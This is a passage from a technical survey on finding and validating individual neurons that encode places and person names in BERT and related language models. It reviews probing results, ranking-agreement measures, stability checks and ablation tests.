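| Optimal sparse probing | Potentially very long runs | Useful neurons differ in their means | Proving which small set is best |

Gurnee and colleagues recommend a plain difference in means when speed matters most. For places and persons in BERT, a reasonable plan is to divide that difference by the standard deviation, then run LCA on standardised activations and compare the two lists. A neuron with a large weight but almost no difference in means is probably correcting for something else, as E does for upper case. If a neuron has a large difference but a small weight, the layer probably contains near copies of it, and its weight should rise when the probe is retrained without them.

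## What has been found for places, persons and finer categories

Few studies have looked for place or person neurons in BERT specifically. The most detailed search for neurons related to word meaning used 73 semantic tags at once, and most of its results are for all the tags together. Two comparisons between names in general and narrower groups of names provide some further evidence for persons, but there is less for places.

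### Semantic tags from 400 neurons

Durrani and colleagues applied Linguistic Correlation Analysis to semantic tags from the Parallel Meaning Bank, with 36,928 sentences for training and 10,600 for testing. They studied BERT-base, ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo called T-ELMo, and XLNet, which is the same size as BERT but learns to predict a sentence's words in varying orders. The table shows how many neurons a retrained probe needed to come within half a percentage point of a probe that used all of them.

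| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Neurons needed | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Accuracy with all neurons | 92.09 | 92.64 | 91.94 | 93.29 |
| Accuracy with those needed | 92.12 | 92.62 | 91.97 | 93.17 |

With a limit of two points instead of half a point, 250 of BERT's neurons were enough, and the accuracy was 91.44 per cent.

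We can't tell from these figures how well the 400 neurons identify persons, because the accuracy is an average over all words. If a tag covered less than 0.5 per cent of the words, the probe could get it wrong every time and still stay within the half-point limit. Durrani and colleagues also don't report a probe retrained on 400 randomly picked neurons, so it isn't clear how much of the 92 per cent depends on which neurons are used.

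### Where the location neurons are

Every layer of BERT contributed to the top neurons for semantic tags, and layers 4 to 7 contributed most. In the other three models, the largest share came from the first layer above the input vectors.

Locations don't follow BERT's overall pattern. Durrani and colleagues report that the neurons for the location tag, LOC, are mainly in the lowest layers of all four models, and for BERT they give layer 0. That should mean the input vectors. (They also give layer 13 for foreign words, and BERT has only 13 layers including the input vectors, so one of the two numbers must be off by one.)

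If the best location neurons really are in layer 0, they respond to words that usually name places, whether or not a word refers to a place in a particular sentence, because context hasn't yet affected the input vectors.

Higher layers may still have good location neurons, because a single probe covered all 13 layers and near copies of a neuron in different layers compete for weight. The paper defines LOC only as "location", so it's unclear whether countries have this tag or another.

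Persons get even less attention. Durrani and colleagues plot the number of neurons for every tag, but they don't discuss persons in the text. The closest result they discuss is that organisations needed more neurons than the tag for comparisons such as "as tall as you". Dalvi and colleagues found a similar contrast in translation models, where locations, an open-ended class of names, needed more neurons than months, a small, closed set of words.

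XLNet and BERT needed the same total number of neurons, but XLNet used far fewer for each tag. BERT must therefore use many of its 400 neurons for several tags, because if tags shared no neurons, each of the 73 would have an average of only 5.5. A neuron on BERT's list for locations is thus quite likely to be on its lists for other tags. The penalties were the same for both models, so they don't explain the difference, though a difference in the scale of the activations might contribute.

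### All person names against names of one origin

The paper that introduced BCN includes a small experiment in which Dalvi and colleagues compared the person tag (PER) from the Parallel Meaning Bank with BCN's much narrower category of Muslim names. They used Linguistic Correlation Analysis to find the minimum number of neurons for each concept, with random tokens as the contrast set for the Muslim names.

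Dalvi and colleagues needed 74 neurons for PER and 19 for Muslim names. They call the experiment preliminary but conclude that BCN makes it possible to find neurons specialised for very specific aspects of language. They don't report in the paper the accuracy of either set, how many neurons the two sets share, or whether the search covered one layer or all of them. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues give the same two counts in *Discovering Latent Concepts in BERT*, a poster about the same work, but don't report the overlap there either.

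The difference between 19 and 74 is weak evidence for specialised neurons. With a random contrast set, the 19 neurons could be responding to names in general, or even to capital letters. Showing that they respond to the origin of a name would require comparing Muslim names with other personal names.

The two concepts also come from different data. The PER tokens come from ordinary sentences, including difficult ones. BCN leaves out most of the difficult cases, and its Muslim names are a small set of words that recur often. We would expect the Muslim names to need fewer neurons even if BERT had no neurons specialised for them.

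Whatever the 19 neurons respond to, it is probably the name itself and not the person. One of the sentences that Dalvi and colleagues discuss lists footballers who were shown a card: "Bookings: Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev". BERT's vectors put Musa in a cluster of names from the Arab region, although nothing in the sentence indicates where he is from. (He is presumably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played in Moscow with the other three.)

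### How far broad and narrow concepts share neurons

In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) measured the overlap between the neurons for a broad concept and those for its narrower ones. They clustered the last-layer vectors of a BERT-base model further trained as a part-of-speech tagger, and had ChatGPT name the clusters. Seventeen of the clusters were kinds of adverb, such as adverbs of time and adverbs of degree, and they pooled these into one broad concept, "adverb". They then used Probeless to rank the neurons for the broad concept and for each narrow one, and counted how many of the top ten were the same.

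They did this for four parts of speech. In an appendix, they repeated it for 29 clusters of person names from the last layer of BERT-base without the extra training.

| Broad concept | Narrow concepts | Average overlap of top ten | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 17 | 0.36 | 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Nouns | 13 | 0.28 | 0.0 and 0.6 |
| Numbers | 17 | 0.23 | 0.0 and 0.5 |
| Adjectives | 17 | 0.21 | 0.0 and 0.6 |
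| Names of persons | 29 | 0.30 | 0.0 and 0.7 |

The average for persons, calculated from the 29 published scores, means that about three of the ten best neurons for person names in general are also among the ten best for a typical narrower group of names. Overlap was highest for a cluster of female names. It was 0.2 for Spanish male names, 0.3 for Irish surnames and 0.4 for tennis players.

The cluster names don't explain the differences in overlap well. ChatGPT gave seven clusters the same name, "List of surnames", and their overlaps range from 0 to 0.6. Either the clusters differ in a way the name doesn't capture, or ten neurons are too few to give a stable result. Each neuron changes the overlap by 0.1, so a few near-ties in the ranking could account for much of the spread.

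An overlap of 0.30 is far above chance, since two random lists of ten from 768 neurons would have an overlap of about 0.013. But some overlap follows from the arithmetic. A broad concept's average activation is the weighted average of its parts. If every comparison uses the same contrast set, the Probeless scores combine in the same way:

R(n, S) = Σ wᵢ R(n, Cᵢ)

where S is the broad concept, the Cᵢ are the narrow ones, and wᵢ is the share of S's tokens that belong to Cᵢ. A neuron with a very high score for one large part can therefore reach the top ten for the whole, even if it does nothing for the other parts. As a rough guide, if a broad concept had 17 equally large parts whose scores were unrelated and normally distributed, the expected overlap would be about 0.05. The measured overlaps are four to seven times that, so the parts do seem to have neurons in common.

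However, those common neurons may have nothing to do with adverbs or names, because Probeless doesn't correct for outlier dimensions. Two outlier dimensions at the top of both lists would be enough for an overlap of 0.2. Comparing unrelated concepts, such as adverbs in general and a cluster of prices, would settle this, but Mousi and colleagues don't report such a comparison. If the overlap there were also around 0.2, most of the figures in the table would mean very little.

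### What this suggests for "place" and "city in California"

Mousi and colleagues didn't test a broad concept of place. If places behave like person names, about three of the ten best neurons for "place" would also be among the ten best for "city in California". Searching for only one of these concepts would therefore miss most of the best neurons for the other. The other seven neurons on the Californian list might respond to something that sets these cities apart, such as Spanish names or American news.

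This is a guess based on other categories. It would be easy to test with BCN, but pooling all of BCN's locations would give a misleading answer, because the Californian entry is so large:

R(n, place) = 0.51 R(n, California) + 0.49 R(n, other locations)

A fairer test would rank the neurons for all places other than California and compare that list with the one for California. Any overlap would then have to come from neurons that respond to both.

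### Probes for narrow groups of places

Mousi and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise narrow groups of places and persons from all 768 neurons in a layer. The table gives some of the results for BERT, and its last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of probe on a control task.

| Cluster, as named by ChatGPT (shortened) | Layer | Tokens | Word types | Accuracy | Accuracy on random labels |
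|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City names | 3 | 130 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| English counties | 3 | 297 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Middle Eastern and North African countries and cities | 9 | 531 | 57 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Locations in New York City | 12 | 205 | 48 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cities and universities in the southeastern US | 12 | 175 | 21 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Russian male names | 9 | 125 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
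| Spanish male names | 12 | 184 | 63 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Surnames | 12 | 3,886 | 832 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

High accuracy isn't surprising for BERT, because the groups are clusters of its own vectors. The results for RoBERTa and XLM-R are more informative, because these models weren't used to form the clusters. Their probes also reached 0.95 on the New York locations, and 0.96 and 0.97 on the southeastern cities and universities. With around a hundred test tokens per group, differences of two or three points between models could be luck.

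A probe that uses a whole layer can easily tell narrow groups of places from other words in all three models. This doesn't show whether ten neurons, or one, would be enough.

### Recent work on text-generating models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly examine feed-forward neurons in much larger models that generate text from left to right. The most relevant ones cover parts of speech, languages, or individual people and places, not the general categories "person" and "place".

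Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, studied nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model unfinished sentences, estimated how much each neuron contributed to predicting the next word, and kept the neurons that contributed unusually often before one part of speech. They found such neurons in all 32 layers, a spread similar to what Durrani and colleagues found in BERT. But a neuron that helps the model produce a noun may not respond to nouns in its input, and the study doesn't separate names from other nouns.

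*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a task in which a model gives antonyms in several languages. Several neurons each perfectly separated cases where the answer should be in Arabic from all the others, but no single neuron controlled the output language. A BERT neuron that perfectly identified places, if one exists, might have an equally limited effect.

The work that comes closest to places and persons is on individual entities. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for one neuron for each of 200 well-known entities, including 48 people and 82 places, in the model Qwen2.5-7B. They used phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation on the last token of the name. After standardising the activations against generic text, they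 scored each neuron by

(average activation)² / standard deviation across the phrases

The top neuron for an entity is therefore one whose value on that name is far from its usual value, whichever phrase the name appears in. For 99 per cent of the entities, this neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The neurons for 26 of the people and 56 of the places also passed a test of whether the model relies on them to recall facts about the entity. The evidence that the neurons matter was weaker in the models from other families.

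The score has a weakness, because Yona and colleagues used only two phrases per entity. Among half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal activations on two phrases by chance, and these can score highly even if their activations are low. For example, a neuron with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 900, while one with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 400. The test of the model's recall should catch many of these chance matches, which may partly explain why 69 of the 200 neurons failed it.

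The neurons that Yona and colleagues found are in early layers, which loosely fits the result for locations in BERT. Both results are what we would expect if models recognise familiar names before they do much with the context. Yona and colleagues argue that their neurons respond to the entity and not to its spelling, since most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the name of Paris in other languages led to the same neuron as "Paris".

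Their full list of neurons complicates this. Troy has the same top neuron as Helen of Troy, and Madrid has the same one as the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the method records the activation. New York and New York City, which end in different words, have different neurons. For at least some entities, then, the neuron seems to depend on the last word of the name, whatever kind of entity it names.

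No neuron on the list looks like a neuron for places in general. The 82 places have 81 different top neurons, and only Japan and the Empire of Japan share one. But the method isn't designed to find a general place neuron. It keeps only the top neuron for each entity, so a neuron that was moderately high on every place could rank second for all 82 and not appear on the list.

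## Checking whether a ranking is right

Nobody knows which of BERT's neurons are the right ones for places, so researchers can't check a ranking against a correct list. Fan and colleagues think it would be impractical to make such a list, because a neuron can respond to several concepts and different sets of neurons can represent the same concept. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, though a poor ranking can pass any of them. They train a classifier on the top neurons, compare the ranking with those from other methods, or repeat the search on different data.

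### Training a classifier on the top neurons

The usual test is to keep only the top neurons of a ranking, train a new classifier on them, and measure its accuracy. Fan and colleagues did this for part-of-speech concepts in BERT, using a linear classifier with no penalty on its weights. The table gives accuracies averaged over all concepts and layers.

| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
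|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 weights | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| L1 weights | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Intersection over union | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on this balanced data. A hundred neurons picked at random reach 92 per cent, and the best ranking raises this to only 98 per cent, though that cuts errors from 8 per cent to 2. An accuracy of 92 per cent on places would therefore be evidence for a ranking only if random neurons did clearly worse.

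Fan and colleagues attribute the high score of random neurons to memorisation by the classifier. Information about parts of speech may instead be spread so widely that any hundred neurons contain most of it. A control task with random labels would help separate the two explanations. Under either, the test is more informative for short lists, since the best ranking leads by 14 points with 30 neurons.

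The test can fail completely for long lists. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) ranked RoBERTa's neurons by how well they indicate a word's position in a phrase. Classifiers trained on the top, bottom and random neurons differed very little in accuracy. With 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons, they did as well as with all of them. That is at least 2,000 neurons, far too many for a useful list of place neurons.

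### Separating the ranking from the classifier

The accuracy also depends on the classifier, which Antverg and Belinkov describe as the first of two pitfalls in studying individual neurons. Researchers often rank neurons with one classifier and then evaluate the ranking with the same type of classifier. A good classifier can then reach high accuracy even if the ranking is bad.

Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 configurations in multilingual BERT, each a combination of a language, a grammatical attribute and a layer. In each configuration, they gave a linear classifier and a Gaussian classifier the same seven neuron rankings. Three rankings came from the linear probe, the Gaussian probe and Probeless. Three more were those rankings reversed, with the supposedly least useful neurons first, and one was random.

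In almost half of the configurations, the results were as one would hope. With either classifier, the normal rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat the reversed ones. In the other configurations, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking:

- In some, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear classifier with its own best ranking, once there were enough neurons.
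- In others, the linear classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian classifier with its own best ranking.

In the first group, the Gaussian classifier wins even with neurons that its own method ranks last, so its wins there don't show that the Gaussian method finds better neurons. Someone who evaluated each ranking only with its own classifier would wrongly conclude that they do.

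Antverg and Belinkov attribute the first group to memorisation. Above a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one in every configuration. The first group includes most of the configurations for parts of speech, where many tokens are pronouns, determiners and other words from small, closed sets. A corpus that keeps repeating a few place names would also make memorisation possible. In the second group, few or none of the informative neurons had activations that fit a Gaussian, and the Gaussian classifier sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label.

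Researchers can isolate the effect of a ranking by keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, each classifier was most accurate with the top-ranked neurons, less accurate with random neurons, and least accurate with the bottom-ranked ones. All three ranking methods therefore tend to put informative neurons near the top.

Surprisingly, the linear classifier in the fixed comparison also did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when the sets of neurons were small. It did better with its own ranking only when the sets were larger. Probeless usually did worse than both. For places, it would make sense to evaluate every ranking with two types of classifier, and to trust a difference between rankings only if it appears with both.

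### Agreement between methods

Fan and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't need a classifier. They assume that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods find it, and they score each method by how well its top neurons match the other methods' top neurons.

For two lists of top neurons, A and B, the overlap is

o(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with each of the other methods.

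NeuronVote also takes the order of the neurons into account. To score a method, it gives each neuron points based on its rank in every other method's list, with more points for higher ranks. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the method's score is how much its own list overlaps with the consensus.

Here is a small example with invented lists of three neurons:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
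|---|---|---|---|
| X (the one being scored) | 4 | 17 | 88 |
| Y | 17 | 4 | 52 |
| Z | 4 | 88 | 30 |

X and Y share two of the four distinct neurons in their lists, so their overlap is 0.5. X and Z also have an overlap of 0.5, so X's AvgOverlap is 0.5. For NeuronVote, suppose that a neuron gets 3, 2 or 1 points for ranking first, second or third in Y, and the same in Z. Neuron 4 gets 5 points in total, neuron 17 gets 3, neuron 88 gets 2, and neurons 52 and 30 get 1 each. The consensus list is 4, 17, 88, which matches X exactly, so X has a NeuronVote of 1. A method's ranking can therefore match the consensus perfectly while overlapping only moderately with each of the rankings used to build it.

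The next table gives the scores for part-of-speech concepts in BERT, averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

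Probeless has the highest NeuronVote score, and its lead grows in the last layer. Between layers 6 and 12, its score falls only from 0.550 to 0.515, while LCA's falls from 0.544 to 0.391. The L2 ranking had the highest accuracy in the classifier test but is well behind on NeuronVote. Without a known correct ranking, there is no way to tell which test is right about L2.

Fan and colleagues found that only some pairs of ranking methods share over 60 per cent of their top neurons, although their summary says this of the methods in general. The overlap reached 66 per cent between Probeless and LCA and 64 per cent between LCA and the L1 ranking, but was 55 per cent between Probeless and L1. The L2 ranking shared at most 29 per cent with any other. The intersection-over-union ranking shared at most 30 per cent with Probeless, although both work directly from the activations. The Gaussian ranking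 had little in common with any of them.

The 64 per cent figure is weak support for either method, because LCA is the L1 classifier with an L2 penalty added. The 66 per cent figure is more interesting, because Probeless trains no classifier.

Antverg and Belinkov also found more agreement than chance would produce. If r methods each pick k neurons at random from N, the expected number that all of them pick is

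N (k/N)^r

Three lists of 100 neurons drawn at random from 768 would share about 1.7 neurons on average. The linear, Gaussian and Probeless lists shared more than that in every configuration.

All of this is indirect evidence for places and persons, because the three semantic tags that Fan and colleagues tested have little to do with names. On these tags, LCA had a higher NeuronVote than Probeless in two of the three BERT layers they report, layer 1 (0.474 against 0.450) and layer 6 (0.541 against 0.501). Probeless was ahead in layer 12 and in all three RoBERTa layers. With only three concepts, gaps of 0.02 or 0.04 could easily be luck, so these results don't favour either method for a search in BERT's lower and middle layers.

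### When the majority is wrong

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that, in their approach, several similar methods that always produce nearly the same ranking can form a "lobby" and outvote a method with a different but correct ranking. To address this, they include many methods that differ in theory and publish the overlap for each pair, so that a lobby would be visible. A new method that found entirely different neurons would also score badly, but they consider this more a theoretical possibility than a practical one.

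They also checked whether the result depends on which methods vote. They compared Probeless with LCA under 15 combinations of the other four methods, and Probeless scored higher in 12, including all seven without the L1 ranking. Its lead over LCA therefore doesn't come from a lobby of classifiers. When L1 was the only voter, LCA won by 0.516 to 0.449, which is a small example of the lobby effect.

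The Gaussian ranking is a harder case for the reply. It has the lowest score of the six, and Fan and colleagues suggest that it needs further investigation. Yet Antverg and Belinkov's linear classifier, which has no obvious reason to favour the Gaussian ranking, did better with small sets of neurons from it than with small sets from the classifier's own ranking. They used multilingual BERT and grammatical attributes, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the Gaussian method may be finding useful neurons that the others miss, and a measure of agreement would give it a lower score for doing so.

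A new method can also score well just because it resembles an old one. Fan and colleagues treat their MeanSelect method's good NeuronVote score, 0.476 in layer 6 of BERT, as a reason for confidence in it. But MeanSelect is the Probeless difference divided by a range, and it overlapped most with Probeless.

The most serious problem in a search for place neurons is that all the methods use the same labels and the same contrast set, so adding more methods can't solve it. If the contrast set doesn't distinguish neurons that respond to capital letters from neurons that respond to places, the methods could all agree in ranking a capital-letter neuron near the top.

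### Repeating the search on different data

If a neuron responds to places in general, it should still rank near the top when the sentences change. There is little published evidence on whether rankings in BERT-family models are this stable. Arps and colleagues provide the closest evidence, although they were asking a different question.

They wanted to know whether the neurons they had found respond to grammar or to meaning. They took the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences hand-marked for grammatical structure, and replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context. For example, "Mr. Vinken is chairman" became "Mr. Vinken is growth". They ran LCA on the original and on both altered versions, then compared the top neurons. The table gives the overlaps as percentages.

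| Share of neurons kept | Expected by chance | Original and one third replaced | Original and two thirds replaced | One third and two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 21.2 | 16.2 | 15.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 25.4 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 59.1 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The top 10 per cent lists share 21 to 27 per cent of their neurons. The top 1 per cent lists contain about 100 neurons each and share 15 to 21 of them, while chance alone would produce an overlap of one. The ranking therefore contains real information, but most of the neurons on each list depend on the version of the text.

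Arps and colleagues conclude that the neurons that capture syntax are different from those that capture meaning. This fits their results, in which the neuron lists for the original and the most altered text had the lowest of the three overlaps at almost every list size. But Arps and colleagues report no comparison between two samples of unaltered text. LCA's lists can differ even between similar datasets when some neurons are near copies of others, so some of the difference between the lists may have nothing to do with meaning.

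A researcher can easily add the missing comparison by splitting the labelled text in two and ranking the neurons on each half. The overlap between the two rankings is then the baseline for every other comparison. The calibrated concept profile measures its noise in a similar way. If two halves of the same news corpus share six of their top ten place neurons, and news and novels share five, the ranking hardly depends on the type of text. If the halves share only two, the ranking is too unstable for a list of ten neurons to be worth publishing.

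For image models, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the bootstrap. They draw many new datasets at random from the original, with replacement, and identify each neuron's concept again on each one. They then give each neuron a set of possible concepts, with a guarantee on how often such a set will include the right one. When ranking neurons for a given concept, one can similarly re-rank them on each new dataset and count how often each neuron reaches the top ten. With labelled tokens, it is safer to draw whole word types than single tokens.

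Yan and colleagues also calculate how much data a reliable score needs. One of the scores they study is AUROC, the probability that a neuron has a higher activation on a randomly chosen place than on a randomly chosen other token. If n is the number of tokens and p the share of them that are places, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured value is off by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2 p (1 − p) n) )

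With 10,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.03 if half the tokens are places and 0.10 if 2 per cent are. These limits hold for one neuron chosen in advance. To cover all 768 neurons in a layer, we divide δ by 768, which raises the limits to 0.05 and 0.16. So if 2 per cent of tokens are places, as in ordinary text, two neurons with measured AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 could really be in the opposite order. The formula gives a worst case, and typical errors are smaller. However, it assumes that tokens are independent, and tokens that repeat the same name are not.

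### Checking the label as well as the neuron

Even in a stable ranking, a neuron can be mislabelled. The top neuron for places, for example, might respond to all names, or only to cities. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies which scores can detect such mistakes.

Their example is a neuron that is active on pets. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

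| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only intersection over union identifies the right label. Reading a neuron's most active tokens and checking that they are places amounts to using the first measure, so it can't rule out that the neuron responds only to cities.

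Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests, which they ran on 18 scores:

- The missing labels test removes half of a concept's labels at random, so the concept becomes too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds the label to random other inputs until the concept is twice as large, so it becomes too broad.

If the original label was right, a good score should fall in both cases. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of neurons. The tests covered neurons in vision and language models, and ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the percentage of real neurons whose score fell.

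| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 | Passes |
| Average precision, with tokens sorted by activation | 99.2 | 95.6 | Borderline |
| Difference in means | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fails |
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fails |

(Average precision is borderline because it fell for only 89.5 per cent of the ideal neurons in the extra labels test, and Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to perfectly balanced data.)

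Probeless uses the difference in means as its score, so the failure of that score matters here. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most failures come from rare concepts. When a concept is rare, removing half of its labels barely changes the score. For example, a perfect place neuron, with an activation of 1 on places and 0 on everything else, has a difference in means of 1. If we remove half the place labels, the places that are still labelled average 1, and the unlabelled places join the contrast set. When one token in a thousand is a place, they raise the contrast average by only 0.0005, so the score falls to 0.9995. In a balanced set, they make up a third of the contrast tokens, and the score falls to 0.67. Probeless is therefore much less prone to this problem on balanced data than the table suggests.

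Correlation avoids the problem in both settings. For a single concept, it ranks neurons in the same order as the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. But the two measures can disagree about which label fits a neuron best, so correlation is better for deciding between "place", "city" and "name".

Correlation also did best in another experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues, on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They scored every neuron with every label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and the difference in means 0.70. Cosine similarity was close behind correlation, but it depends heavily on a neuron's average activation, which is a drawback in BERT because its neurons don't have a natural zero.

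Yan and colleagues found that accuracy stabilises with less data than the other scores they simulated. But for a rare concept, it is stable largely because the few inputs containing the concept barely affect it. In one of their simulations, the neuron is active on 5 per cent of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1 per cent. Activation matches the concept's presence or absence on 95 per cent of inputs, yet fewer than 2 per cent of the inputs that activate the neuron contain the concept.

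Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. Capital letters can produce a high correlation as well as a high accuracy.

### Checks for a claimed place neuron

Suppose neuron 300 in layer 6 ranks first for places. These checks are in rough order of effort, and all of them should use place names that were not used to produce the ranking.

1. **Other neurons.** Compare its score with those of all 767 others in the layer. If the claim is about a group of ten, compare the group with several hundred random groups of ten, using the same classifier for all of them.
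2. **Other labels.** Calculate its correlation with "place", "city", "name", "capitalised word" and "first word of a sentence", all on the same tokens. If "name" has the highest correlation, the neuron needs a different label.
3. **Other contrasts.** Rank the neurons again with persons as the contrast set, then with capitalised words that aren't names. A place neuron should stay near the top both times.
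4. **Another kind of method.** If the ranking came from a difference in means, train a linear probe, and vice versa. When the neuron is missing from the new list, look for near copies of it before rejecting it.
5. **Resampled names.** Draw the word types again a hundred times, with repetition, and report how often the neuron reaches the top ten.
6. **Another source.** Repeat the search on text of a different kind that people have labelled by hand, and compare the change with the difference between two halves of the original text.
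7. **The same word in two senses.** Check that the neuron's activation differs between Washington the city and Washington the president. If it doesn't, the neuron may be responding to the word alone.

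## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

Even a neuron that passes all these checks may have no effect on BERT's predictions. The second pitfall Antverg and Belinkov identify in studying individual neurons is showing that a neuron encodes a property without considering whether the model uses it.

### Changing the probe or changing the model

Researchers use "removing" a neuron to mean two kinds of experiment. In the first, they delete the neuron from the saved activations and run a probe on the rest. If the probe's accuracy on places falls from 95 to 80 per cent, the probe relied on the neuron. This doesn't show whether BERT itself uses the neuron, because BERT computed the activations before researchers deleted it from them.

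In the second experiment, the researchers replace the neuron's value after, for example, layer 6, then run layers 7 to 12 on the altered vector. If BERT's predictions change, something in those layers depended on the neuron.

The two experiments can give conflicting results. A probe may use a capital-letter neuron to correct for upper case, even though BERT never makes that correction. A probe may also give no weight to a neuron that BERT uses, because another neuron already gives the probe nearly the same signal.

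### A test on hidden place names

BERT is trained to predict hidden words, and the same task can test whether it uses a neuron. The experimenter hides the place name in a sentence such as "We talked about Paris all evening" and records the probabilities that BERT gives to a list of place names, a list of person names and all other words. The experimenter then changes the neuron's value at the gap and records the probabilities again. The lists should contain only names that are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, because BERT fills each gap with one token. The sentence should also make sense with a person's name in the gap, because after "She flew to" the context will favour a place whatever the neuron's value.

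The search measured activations on visible names, but the name at the gap is hidden, so a neuron that activates strongly on "Paris" may not activate there. A useful first check is whether the neuron's average activation differs between gaps that hide places and gaps that hide persons. If it doesn't, a better test is to hide "France" in "Paris is the capital of France", leave "Paris" visible, and change the neuron's activation on "Paris".

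Suppose a neuron averages 1.5 on places, 0.3 on persons and 0.2 on ordinary text, and its value at the gap is 1.7. The table shows three ways to change that value.

| Change | New value | Expected result if BERT uses the neuron for places | Side effects to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | Place names lose probability | Worse predictions at gaps for persons, verbs and other words; punctuation or very common words as answers |
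| Set to the mean of ordinary text | 0.2 | Place names lose probability | The same, plus changes in any other category the neuron tracks, such as tense |
| Shift from the place mean towards the person mean | 1.7 + (0.3 − 1.5) = 0.5 | Person names gain probability from place names | Answers that aren't names or don't fit the grammar; changes at other gaps in the sentence |

Zero is close to this neuron's usual value, but it would be extreme for a neuron whose usual value is −4. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), a study of neurons that express facts in several languages, makes the related point that a feed-forward neuron at zero still carries information, so zero isn't an ideal baseline.

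Setting the neuron to its mean avoids extreme values, but the mean has to come from ordinary text. In a balanced set, where half the tokens are places, the mean would be about 0.85, which is still partway towards the neuron's value on places. The shift is the most demanding of the three tests because it predicts which words should gain probability as well as which should lose it.

### Grammatical attributes in multilingual BERT and XLM-R

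Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing and shifting in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT and XLM-R, using English, Spanish and French text. They tested number, tense and gender. These attributes are morphological (they concern the forms of words), so the results apply to places and persons only by analogy.

They didn't hide any words. The model read a whole sentence, they changed the top neurons on every word that had the attribute, and the model then predicted the word at each of those positions. They used two measures:

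- The error rate is the share of words that the model gets wrong after the change.
- Correct lemma, wrong value (CLWV) is the share of all predictions that keep the word's dictionary form but change the attribute. If the attribute is tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" does not.

A change that affects only the attribute should give a high CLWV and few other errors.

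Zeroing neurons had very little effect. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, CLWV stayed very low and the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if". With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, it often predicted meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first worked better than starting with the highest-ranked.

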